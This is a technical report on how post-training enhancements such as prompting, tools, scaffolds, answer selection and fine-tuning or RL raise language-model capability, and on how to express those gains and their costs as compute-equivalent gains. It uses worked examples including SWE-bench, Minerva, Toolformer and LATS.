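# Post-training enhancements and scaffolding: how much capability they add and how to measure it

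## What can be changed after a model has been pretrained

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers have the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large dataset and adjust the parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The result of pretraining is a base model. A post-training enhancement is any technique applied after pretraining to improve what the model can do, from wording a request better to running a second round of training.

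Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), the survey that much of this subject builds on, usually estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This gives about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Inference compute is what the trained model uses each time it runs on a task, and it grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes. An enhancement can require compute once, to set it up, and can also change how much the model uses each time it runs. This report gives the setup compute as a share of pretraining compute, and the enhanced model's inference compute as a multiple of the unenhanced model's.

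According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger initial training runs. A finished pretraining run is therefore a poor guide to what people will later get the model to do. This raises several practical questions: how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement (the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG), which enhancements still help current models, how much of a published score is due to the software around the model, and whether gains add up when developers combine enhancements. Forecasters also want to separate the contributions to AI progress of scale, post-training and algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They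 often quote effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. Developers and regulators want to know what a given model can do today, how much it may improve after release, and who can afford to improve it.

### One bug, from a bare model to a trained agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method for scoring them. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, with one attempt at each unless a source states otherwise. SWE-bench, for example, is a benchmark of real software bugs. It has 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects, according to *MAGIS* (2024). For each task, the system receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the benchmark's makers ran each project's tests to confirm that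 some failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.

A patch solves the task if those tests now pass and nothing that worked before has broken. *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, labels near misses separately, such as "Breaking Resolved" for a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else, and counts none of them as solved. Some of the original tasks were unsolvable because the issue text was vague or the tests were misleading. OpenAI tried to remove these in SWE-bench Verified, which *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes as 500 tasks vetted by professional developers.

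Suppose the issue is that a date library crashes when someone asks for "one year later" on 29 February. A bare model takes in one piece of text and returns another. Somebody has to paste in the issue and whatever code fits in the input, and the model writes a patch in one go, without opening another file or running anything. The choice of what to paste matters because the model can only guess at the faulty function if it isn't included. The *MAGIS* experiments supplied the files that needed changing, so the system didn't have to search the project for them.

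A better prompt changes the input text but leaves the parameters, the task and the marking the same. The prompt might include a solved bug as an example (few-shot prompting) or ask the model to reason before it answers (chain of thought), so that it notes that 29 February 2025 doesn't exist before it edits the code. Chain of thought makes the output longer, which Davidson and colleagues estimate raises the running cost by up to tenfold.

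A model can also be given a tool. Software scans the model's output for a command, such as a search for every line that alters a year, runs it, and adds the result to the model's input. The parameters can stay the same, but the model now has information it couldn't get before.

A scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its input and runs it in a loop. With a scaffold, the model can find a function, edit it, run the project's tests, read the error message and try again, perhaps dozens of times. People usually call the model and scaffold together an agent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and attributes its advantage over the plain Claude model to design and integration choices rather than extra training. A fixed-model comparison isolates what a scaffold contributes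 by keeping the model the same and changing only the scaffold or the prompt.

The whole scaffold can also run ten times on the same bug, with a selection step that picks one of the ten patches. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at the date bug has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass@10 is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. But a user wants one patch, and picking one at random still gives a 20% chance of success. A useful selector's success rate falls between these two figures. The selector can't use the benchmark's own tests, because those are used to score the result, so it has to rely on tests that the model wrote itself, a vote among the candidates, or a verifier, which is a model trained to rate solutions.

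The methods described so far can leave the model's parameters unchanged, but fine-tuning changes them by training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. For bug fixing, a developer can train on issues paired with good patches, or use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many bugs and training reinforces the attempts that pass the tests. The prompt, tools and scaffold can all stay the same, and each answer need not cost more than before. Fine-tuning requires access to the parameters. Outsiders have that access for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For other models, they depend on the developer to offer fine-tuning.

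### The five types

Davidson and colleagues sort the enhancements in their survey into five types.

| Type | What it covers | Examples | The model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use new tools | Toolformer (calculator, search engine, calendar and others), WebGPT (web browser) | Changed in both examples, by light fine-tuning |
| Prompting | Changing the input text to steer behaviour and reasoning | Few-shot prompting, chain of thought | Unchanged |
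| Scaffolding | Programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it | Tree of Thoughts (a search through partial lines of reasoning), AutoGPT | Unchanged |
| Solution choice | Generating several candidate solutions and choosing between them | Majority vote, a verifier that rates 100 candidates | Unchanged, though a verifier needs training of its own |
| Data | Producing more or better data for fine-tuning | Carefully cleaned scientific papers, explanations written by a larger model | Changed |

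The types overlap, as acknowledged in a footnote to the classification, because scaffolds, like selection methods, commonly generate several candidate solutions. Fine-tuning causes more confusion because it is a method used in several of the types. WebGPT, for example, is a tool enhancement that works through fine-tuning, and its strongest version adds a selection step.

The survey's "solution choice" label is misleading for AlphaCode, a code-writing model, because five of the six techniques listed under it change how the model trains. Those five raised the share of problems solved by a one-billion-parameter version from 6.7% to 12.4%. The sixth is a selection step, which groups candidate programs by how they behave and submits one from each of the ten largest groups. Adding it left the figure at 12.2%, so the whole gain at that model size, with 1,000 candidates per problem, came from training.

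Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for many scaffolds because there is no unenhanced score to compare with. A model without scaffolding can't run laboratory equipment or play Minecraft at all.

### Where pretraining stops

In 2023 it was reasonable to assume that everything done after pretraining added little compute. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of pretraining compute in the survey. Toolformer's fine-tuning used roughly $10^{19}$ FLOP, compared with $1.5\times10^{22}$ for pretraining its base model. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, estimated that pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute when lawmakers were drafting the EU AI Act.

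Reinforcement learning has changed this. The same essay estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 5% of pretraining compute overtakes pretraining within a year, and then has to slow down because the total budget becomes the limit. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, claims in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it spent more compute on post-training the model than had gone into pretraining its base. Cursor's page on the later Composer 2.5 attributes 85% of that model's compute to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

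Both figures are company statements without a breakdown, and the 85% may well include some continued pretraining. Cursor is also unusual because it starts from an existing base model, so its own money goes into later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides more controlled evidence, though from tiny models. The best split of a fixed budget gave RL about 20% at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680 million. Nearby splits did almost as well, so the exact shares mean little, but the upward trend with model size held.

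Pretraining and post-training are also becoming harder to separate. Generating synthetic training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget, according to Epoch AI, and the text came from GPT-4o, which had already been post-trained. RL can also start before pretraining ends. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to intermediate pretraining checkpoints, and it worked. This matters for measurement because a CEG compares an enhanced model with an unenhanced one, and when RL makes up a large part of training, the analyst has to specify which model counts as unenhanced.

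### Drawing out an ability and adding one

DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of RL, according to Epoch AI. The model may already have been able to solve most of those problems and learned to do so reliably, or it may have gained an ability it had lacked. Elicitation means getting a model to show the abilities it already has. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance on a test and what the same model can do with better elicitation.

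Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why it matters whether fine-tuning surfaced a latent ability or taught a new one. A latent ability may surface with very little data and compute, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. Teaching a new ability takes more of both, and the amount needed is more predictable. The score before fine-tuning doesn't show which case applies, because a model can score the same whether the ability is latent or absent.

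With prompting the answer is fairly clear, because the parameters don't change and whatever improved was already within the model's reach. Tools are different again. A calculator adds arithmetic to the system and none to the model. The hard case is fine-tuning, and for that Donoway and colleagues propose counting the information that training writes into the parameters. For each of n training examples, take the model's loss on the correct answer (in effect its surprise, which one can express in bits) just before it trains on that example. Add these up, and subtract what the finished model would incur on n fresh examples:

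$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the parameters before example i and $\theta^*$ for the final ones. The intuition is that if performance rises sharply after the model has absorbed only a few bits from training, those bits probably didn't contain the ability. The support for this is theorems and toy models, so it is more a way of framing the question than a ready test.

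A more common approach is to give the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should lead at one attempt and lose its lead as attempts increase, because the base model eventually produces the same solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. For factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that the trained models were well ahead at up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed towards 256. This suggests that RL mostly made the models more likely to give facts they had already stored but rarely produced.

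Agents seem to behave differently, with trained agents keeping their lead over their base models when both get more attempts. In *KARL* (2026), the best of two attempts by a trained search agent scored higher than the best of sixteen by its base model. The base model might still catch up with more attempts, since the factual-recall curves only drew close near 256. The tool-use experiments in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) are better evidence, because the trained agent's lead widened as attempts increased. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that trained agents stayed ahead, across several training algorithms. However, the tool-use study attributes its result to RL shifting the agent towards those of its existing strategies that more often led to correct reasoning later on, so whether the agent gained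 a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of RL depends on what the base model can already do. In a toy experiment, three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each task chained two to four of these operations together. After practising the operations separately, all three models performed them almost perfectly but never solved a chain, even with 64 tries at each of 150 problems. RL then didn't improve two of the models, because they had no successes to reward. The third had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and RL raised its pass rate on the test problems from zero to 48%.

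So the three models had different prospects even though they all scored zero. Training one of the two stuck models on just 100 solved chains raised its pass rate to 6%, and RL then raised it to 45%. Synthetic puzzles and models of under two billion parameters are a long way from fixing bugs, and Qu doesn't claim otherwise. Her results also show that testing a skill in isolation can miss it. Some models that had seen the add-three operation only inside chains failed nearly every isolated test of it, but still used it correctly within complete solutions.

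## How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

A gain of five percentage points may take twice the training compute on one benchmark and fifty times on another. An analyst therefore can't rank enhancements by points when their developers tested them on different benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues convert points into training compute, which is a usable common unit because more of it improves plain models on most tests. Their procedure has four steps:

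1. Measure the score p of a plain model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p\* of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a plain model would score p\*.
4. Divide one by the other:

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

The procedure assumes compute-optimal training, meaning the developer split the compute between model size and data to get the best performance. It also assumes that the extra compute in C′ would go into more ordinary pretraining, not into data chosen for the benchmark. The resulting CEG applies only to the benchmark and model family used to calculate it. For example, a calculator with a CEG of 5 on an arithmetic benchmark doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute, which would be better at nearly everything, not just arithmetic.

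### Bounds and fitted curves

The difficulty is in step 3, since hardly anyone trains the larger plain model just to find out. If a small enhanced model happens to outscore a larger plain model that already exists, the analyst has a lower bound. Plain models would need more than the larger model's compute to match the enhanced one, so

$$\text{CEG}>\frac{C_{\text{large, plain}}}{C_{\text{small, enhanced}}}$$

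This method assumes only that more compute doesn't make plain models worse, and nothing about the shape of a curve. But the bound depends heavily on which models were available for comparison. Google's PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on 780 billion tokens, so the compute ratio between any two equals the ratio of their sizes. Every bound from that family is therefore about 8, 9 or 67, whatever the enhancement.

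With plain models at three or more scales, the analyst can instead fit a curve, P = f(C), that gives the plain score for any amount of compute. Reading the curve backwards from the enhanced score gives a point estimate:

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{f^{-1}(P_{\text{enhanced}})}{C_{\text{enhanced}}}$$

Davidson and colleagues mostly use a log-linear curve, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. That can't hold indefinitely, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI later analyzed reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's o1 performed as well on a set of difficult science questions as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times the training compute.

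The log-linear version is easy to work by hand. If R times more compute adds D points to a plain model, and the enhancement adds Δ points, then

$$\text{CEG}=R^{\Delta/D}$$

If ten times more compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, an enhancement that adds 5 points has a CEG of $10^{5/10}$, or about 3.2. If ten times more compute adds only 1 point on a second benchmark, an enhancement that adds the same 5 points there has a CEG of $10^{5/1}$, or 100,000.

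The enhancement helped equally on both benchmarks. The second CEG is much larger because plain models hardly improve on that benchmark with more compute, and it is also very sensitive to small errors in estimating that improvement. If ten times more compute actually adds 2 points rather than 1, the CEG drops from 100,000 to about 320. The same one-point correction on the first benchmark, from 10 to 11, only lowers the CEG from 3.2 to 2.8.

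### Three published calculations

Process-based verification trains a verifier for mathematics on solutions in which people have marked each step as right or wrong. The usual alternative, outcome-based verification, checks only the final answer. Marking each step raised the pass rate by about 8 points. To convert this gain into compute, Davidson and colleagues compared two models that used outcome-based verification. The smaller model scored 52%, and the larger one, with about 200 times the pretraining compute, scored 72%. Since 200 times more compute added 20 points, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for 8 points is $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

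This is a fairly sound use of the method because the enhanced score lies between two measured scores, so the curve only has to be roughly right over a range where there is data. If the true gain were 7 points, the CEG would be about 6, and if it were 9 points, the CEG would be about 11. However, the "plain" system already has a verifier, so the figure measures only the gain from using a better verifier instead of an ordinary one.

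The LATS calculation extrapolates well beyond its data. LATS is a scaffold that explores many sequences of actions as a branching tree and uses feedback to decide which branch to extend. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, it scored 71, while ReAct, an earlier and simpler agent, scored 32. To convert points into compute, Davidson and colleagues used a 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with plain prompting and assumed that GPT-4 had ten times the training compute. The 39-point gain then gives a compute-equivalent gain of $10^{39/15}$, or about 400.

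This line is based on only two models, so we can't check whether the relationship is really a straight line, and the gain is 2.6 times the score difference between them. OpenAI hasn't published the compute of either model. If the true ratio of their compute were 5, the CEG would be about 66, and if it were 20, about 2,400. The exchange rate between score and compute also comes from plain prompting, while both scores used to calculate the gain come from agents. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain. Their summary table instead gives LATS a lower bound of 10, based on the coding benchmark HumanEval, where GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting.

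Minerva is PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers that were cleaned to preserve their mathematical notation. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which gives a CEG above 67. A log-linear fit to the original PaLM models gives an estimated CEG of 1,700. Adding majority voting, in which the model answers each problem many times and submits the most common answer, raises this estimate to 1,200,000.

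The bound comes from an observed comparison, but the two fitted values aren't credible, especially the larger one. Even starting from the smallest PaLM, 1.2 million times more compute is about $4.5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, some 18,000 times what the largest PaLM used, so almost the whole estimate covers a range of compute with no model to check it against. Plain PaLM also improved slowly on MATH, much like the invented benchmark, where scores rise 1 point per tenfold increase in compute. On GSM8K, an easier mathematics benchmark, the same fits give 5 for the fine-tuning and 6 with voting. Davidson and colleagues describe some of these values as implausibly high and suspect that the log-linear curve is wrong.

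Epoch AI also objects to very large CEGs because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's largest. Filling the gap with synthetic text would probably change how performance scales. A CEG in the millions therefore corresponds to a training run that nobody could carry out in the form the calculation assumes.

### How the measure fails

Minerva's fitted values show a flat baseline, where extra compute barely helps the plain model. Two warning signs of a flat baseline are that plain models of very different sizes score about the same and that fitting a different curve changes the CEG estimate a lot. If plain performance plateaus below the enhanced score, no amount of compute can match that score and the CEG is undefined, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out.

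Baseline scores can even fall as models get larger. On Aqua, a set of algebra questions, a plain model with 175 billion parameters scored below one with 52 billion. The formula therefore gave chain of thought a CEG of 0.05, as if the prompt did harm, although it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. In their own experiments on small models, Gundlach and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing all versions at a level of performance that every version reached, so they don't need to extrapolate.

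Undertrained comparison models also inflate the result. If the large plain model had too little data for its size, a better-planned run could have reached the same score with less compute, and the bound wrongly counts the wasted compute as part of the enhancement's gain. One sign of this problem is a model family in which every size was trained on the same number of tokens.

PaLM is such a family, and a rough correction is possible. The Chinchilla scaling law predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its number of parameters and training tokens. With Gundlach and colleagues' constants, a model of about 35 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would match the loss of the largest PaLM with a little over a quarter of the compute. The smallest PaLM was already close to optimal, so the bound of 67 for Minerva falls to about 18. Models with equal loss may score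 differently on MATH, so 18 is only approximate, but a correction of this size matters more than most of the differences between enhancements.

When a CEG estimate compares models from different families, it also reflects their other differences, such as architecture and training data. Two of the thirteen CEG estimates in the survey by Davidson and colleagues have this problem. One is for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that roughly matched ChatGPT after being fine-tuned on explanations from larger models. ChatGPT's training compute isn't public, and the plausible range was 4 to 24 times Orca's. The published CEG of about 10 is the middle of that range.

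Models that share a name can differ in the same way. Epoch AI had to assume that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Later models in a series also benefit from better pretraining methods, so some of the improvement along a curve drawn through them comes from those methods rather than from compute. This makes the curve too steep and the enhancement look smaller than it was.

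The choice of benchmark can also inflate a CEG. People who invent a technique choose which benchmarks to test it on, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that they are more likely to include a bigger plain model for comparison when their method compares well with it. The survey also normally keeps the highest CEG among the valid pairs of models for each benchmark, which raises its estimates further. A gain that shrinks on similar benchmarks is a sign of this bias. For example, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, has a CEG above 3,900 on the human preference ratings that its training aimed to raise, but little or no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

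Tasks that no bare model can attempt, such as playing Minecraft, have no CEG. The best substitute is to compare one scaffold with another, as in the HotpotQA calculation with LATS and ReAct, or to use a benchmark that a bare model can also attempt, such as HumanEval. Both methods leave out the scaffold's largest effect, which is making the task possible at all.

### When the gain varies with scale

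The gain as defined so far is how much more compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one. It could also be defined as how much compute the enhancement saves while keeping the plain model's score. Davidson and colleagues note that the two measures give the same result only if the gain is the same at every scale.

Suppose a plain model scores 40% with 100 units of compute and needs 1,000 units to reach 50%. With the enhancement, 20 units are enough for 40% and 100 units for 50%. A developer with a budget of 100 units could describe the gain in two ways:

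- With the enhancement, 100 units give 50%. A plain model would need 1,000, so the CEG is 10.
- Without it, 100 units give 40%. An enhanced model would need only 20, so the CEG is 5.

Both numbers are correct. They are horizontal distances between the same two curves, one measured at 50% and the other at 40%. At any given budget, "more compute to match" gives the larger number if the gain grows with scale and the smaller number if the gain shrinks.

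Gundlach and colleagues use the compute-saved form and treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so the improved method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C. They applied this to a change in pretraining, the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of neural network) to Transformers (the kind behind current language models). The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easy target for prediction error and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute in use in 2017 gives a gain of about 77, so it would be misleading to quote any one of these figures as the gain from Transformers.

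It takes more than one measurement to tell whether a gain varies with model size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) proposes testing each improvement at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one, and calls an improvement compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at the higher level. To do the same for post-training enhancements, evaluators would measure plain and enhanced models at two or more sizes and report each CEG with the model size.

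The choice of reference matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the model runs on each token. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x. The mixture-of-experts design gives a fixed advantage, and all the growth comes from LSTMs falling further behind as compute increases. An old or weak baseline can therefore produce a steep trend even if nobody has discovered anything new.

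### Recording what the gain costs

A CEG measures only the benefit of an enhancement, so a report should also give the compute needed to set it up once and to run it. When the same model is pretrained and then fine-tuned, the setup compute as a share of pretraining compute is the ratio of fine-tuning tokens to pretraining tokens. For the process-based verifier, Davidson and colleagues counted 800,000 marked steps of about 50 tokens, each used twice, for a total of 80 million tokens. That is about 0.001% of the 10 trillion tokens they guessed for pretraining. For Minerva, they compared 710,000 chip-hours of fine-tuning with 7.4 million of pretraining, a ratio of about 10%.

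The inference compute of LATS can be estimated by counting calls to the model. On HumanEval, LATS tries 5 options at each of up to 8 levels of its tree and calls the model twice for each option, once to propose an action and once to reflect on it. It therefore makes up to $5\times8\times2=80$ calls, compared with one for plain prompting.

| Enhancement and test | CEG | One-time cost | Running cost |
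|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based verification, mathematics | About 8 | About 0.001% | 1, relative to outcome-based verification |
| LATS, HumanEval | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
| Minerva fine-tuning, MATH | Over 67, before correcting for undertraining | About 10% | 1 |
| Minerva with majority voting, MATH | No credible estimate | About 10% | Over 64 |
| Reasoning training, mathematics and science | About 10, with a range of 1 to 100 | Probably under 20% | 10–20 in output tokens, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

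The added inference compute must be measured against the same baseline as the gain. Process-based verification appears to add none because its baseline, ordinary verification, already generates and rates many candidate solutions. Compared with generating a single answer, a verifier that rates 100 candidates uses about 200 times as much compute. These compute figures exclude labour, which can be the larger expense. At five seconds a step, marking 800,000 steps takes more than 1,100 hours.

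Reasoning models do better partly because of their training and partly because they write more before answering, which raises the cost of running them. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and attributed the gain about equally to the training and the longer output. The same training should therefore give a smaller CEG when the model is allowed fewer tokens.

Running an enhancement once, to show that a model can do something dangerous or valuable, takes trivial compute next to pretraining. For a product with millions of users, the compute needed to run the enhancement can decide whether it is worth having. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that a single inference (one token, for a language model) takes roughly the square root of the training compute. A plain model trained with ten times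 the compute would then need only about three times as much compute per token. An enhancement with a CEG of 10 that multiplies running compute by 80 therefore saves training compute but takes much more compute to use than that model.

The break-even point can come quickly. GPT-3 uses about $3\times10^{11}$ FLOP per token. Training a larger plain model instead of applying an enhancement of this kind to GPT-3 would take an extra $2.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP, nine times GPT-3's own training compute. It would save about 77 times GPT-3's per-token compute on every token of plain output, so the savings would equal the extra training compute after roughly 120 billion tokens. When Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* appeared, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

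### Trading training compute for inference compute

An enhancement that needs a lot of compute to run in effect substitutes inference compute for the training compute a developer could have used to reach the same performance. Villalobos and Atkinson measured how far such substitutions can go before they stop being worthwhile, which they defined as the point where the exchange rate for a further saving is worse than six to one. Some techniques do the reverse and use more training compute to reduce the compute needed to run the model.

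| Technique | Extra compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times more training | 5 times less inference |
| Pruning, which removes parameters and retrains | About 10 times more training | About 10 times less inference |
| Many attempts at a coding problem, with 10 submitted | 28 times more inference | 10 times less training |
| Many attempts, with all of them checked | 1,000,000 times more inference | 1,000 times less training |

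Their rule of thumb is that one technique saves about a factor of ten in compute on one side in exchange for an increase of somewhat more than a factor of ten on the other. They expect combinations of techniques to reach only a factor of 100 to 1,000, because techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. For example, pruning a model and training a smaller one on more data both save compute by reducing the number of parameters.

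The millionfold case requires a task where checking an answer takes little effort and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing a program with automatic tests or a formal proof. Even then, Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in it, because they extended their curve over twice the range of their data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, extra attempts eventually stopped helping, and they suspect the same would happen in coding with enough attempts. Extra compute at inference also replaces less training as a system approaches a perfect score. In the board game Hex, weaker programs could make up for ten times less training with about 40 times more search, but close to perfect play, more search could no longer make up for less training.

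These rates are a useful check on a CEG. LATS on HumanEval uses 80 times the inference compute for a gain equivalent to at least 10 times the training compute, which is in the normal range. Minerva's fitted values imply that majority voting, with 64 attempts per problem, multiplied the gain by about 700. That would be far better than a one-for-one exchange of inference compute for training compute, whereas repeated sampling with a limited number of submissions did worse than one for one on coding. This is another reason to reject the figure of 1,200,000.

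Epoch AI later asked how a developer should divide its compute if the exchange is available. Suppose β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. Starting from training compute T and total inference compute I, every combination $(10^{-\beta t}T,\;10^{\alpha t}I)$ performs equally well, and total compute is lowest where

$$\alpha I=\beta T$$

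Training should therefore get a share α/(α+β) of the total compute. If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces one of inference, the two should get equal shares. A developer spending 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then spend 10 on each and give users the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. If one order of magnitude of training replaces two of inference, training should get two thirds. The split isn't very sensitive to the exchange rate, since α would have to be about ten times β, or a tenth of it, before one share was much larger than the other. This result assumes that the developer can predict demand and that training compute can still be traded for inference compute. Epoch AI considers a failure of the second assumption the most likely reason for the conclusion to be wrong.

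*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) chooses the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k together, under one compute budget that covers training (6ND) and inference (2Nk). The best choice shifts strongly towards small models trained on far more data than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, because a smaller model uses less compute per attempt.

This complicates the first step of the CEG procedure, which calls for a plain model trained with the least compute for its score. A developer who plans for repeated sampling has good reason to train a model with more compute than its single-attempt score requires. If that model is used as the small enhanced model in a lower bound, its extra compute goes into the denominator and makes the CEG too low, whereas using it as the large plain model makes the CEG too high.

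## Measured gains from tools, fine-tuning and answer selection

Most published CEGs are for techniques from 2021 to 2023, applied to GPT-3 and other models of its generation. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from results in the original papers, without running their own experiments. They aren't highly confident in any single figure, but they think the figures together show the typical benefit, which for most techniques was equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Developers have since built many of these techniques into released models, so the figures mostly describe past gains from adding a technique to a model that lacked it.

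### Tools and retrieval

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is above 20. On question answering, it beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model without tools, for a CEG above 7. Access to a translator did not significantly improve its translation.

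The bound of 20 is too high because GPT-3 had too little training data for its size. Under the Chinchilla law, with the constants used to correct the Minerva bound, a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would match the loss of the largest GPT-3 with a third of the compute. Toolformer's base model was already close to optimal, so the Toolformer bound falls to about 7. Other bounds that use the largest GPT-3 as the plain model shrink by a similar factor. This correction is as approximate as the one for Minerva.

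WebGPT gave GPT-3 a web browser. Its developers collected 6,209 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer open-ended questions and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, which took about 0.01% of pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues report a CEG of about 13, but this measures the effect of adding demonstrations, not of adding the browser. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from a 13-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion one. They put the compute needed to run WebGPT at 1 times that of GPT-3, which seems low for a system that has to read web pages.

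A stronger version of WebGPT added answer selection. It wrote several answers and submitted the one that a reward model rated highest, a method called best-of-n. The developers had trained the reward model on about 21,500 human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, combining WebGPT with best-of-n helped a 760-million-parameter model more than increasing its size to 175 billion parameters, so the CEG is above 220. TruthfulQA probably exaggerates the gain. A 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT with no browser also beat the largest GPT-3 on it, which suggests that plain models improve little on this benchmark as they grow.

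RETRO retrieves text without any command from the model. As the model predicts the next token, software searches a large database of short text sequences for those most similar to the current text, and extra layers let the model use them in its prediction. Adding retrieval to an existing model took under 3.3% of pretraining compute and raised inference compute by less than 10%.

The gain depended almost entirely on the dataset. On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the smallest model with retrieval (172 million parameters) predicted text better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it, a CEG of 43. On C4, a large sample of web text, the bounds on the CEG were 8 and 17, depending on which models Davidson and colleagues compared. On Curation Corpus and LAMBADA, retrieval made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if retrieval helps only when the database contains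 text similar to what the model has to predict.

Web search and code execution are now ordinary features of chat assistants. Developers have moved beyond training models to imitate human demonstrations, and *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* reports that reinforcement learning (RL) has become the preferred way to train models to use tools.

### Choosing among answers

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematical word problems, then fine-tuned the same model to predict which solutions were correct. At test time, the original model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, and this verifier picked the one it rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, so the CEG is above 26, or about 9 after the correction for undertraining. The models without verifiers had also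 been fine-tuned on the same problems, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of answer selection.

Training the verifier took about 0.05% of pretraining compute. Answering a question this way takes 200 times as much compute as generating a single answer with the same model, so even a model 29 times smaller uses about seven times as much compute as the 175-billion-parameter model uses for a single answer. Later work improved the verifier, for example by training it on individual steps (process-based verification).

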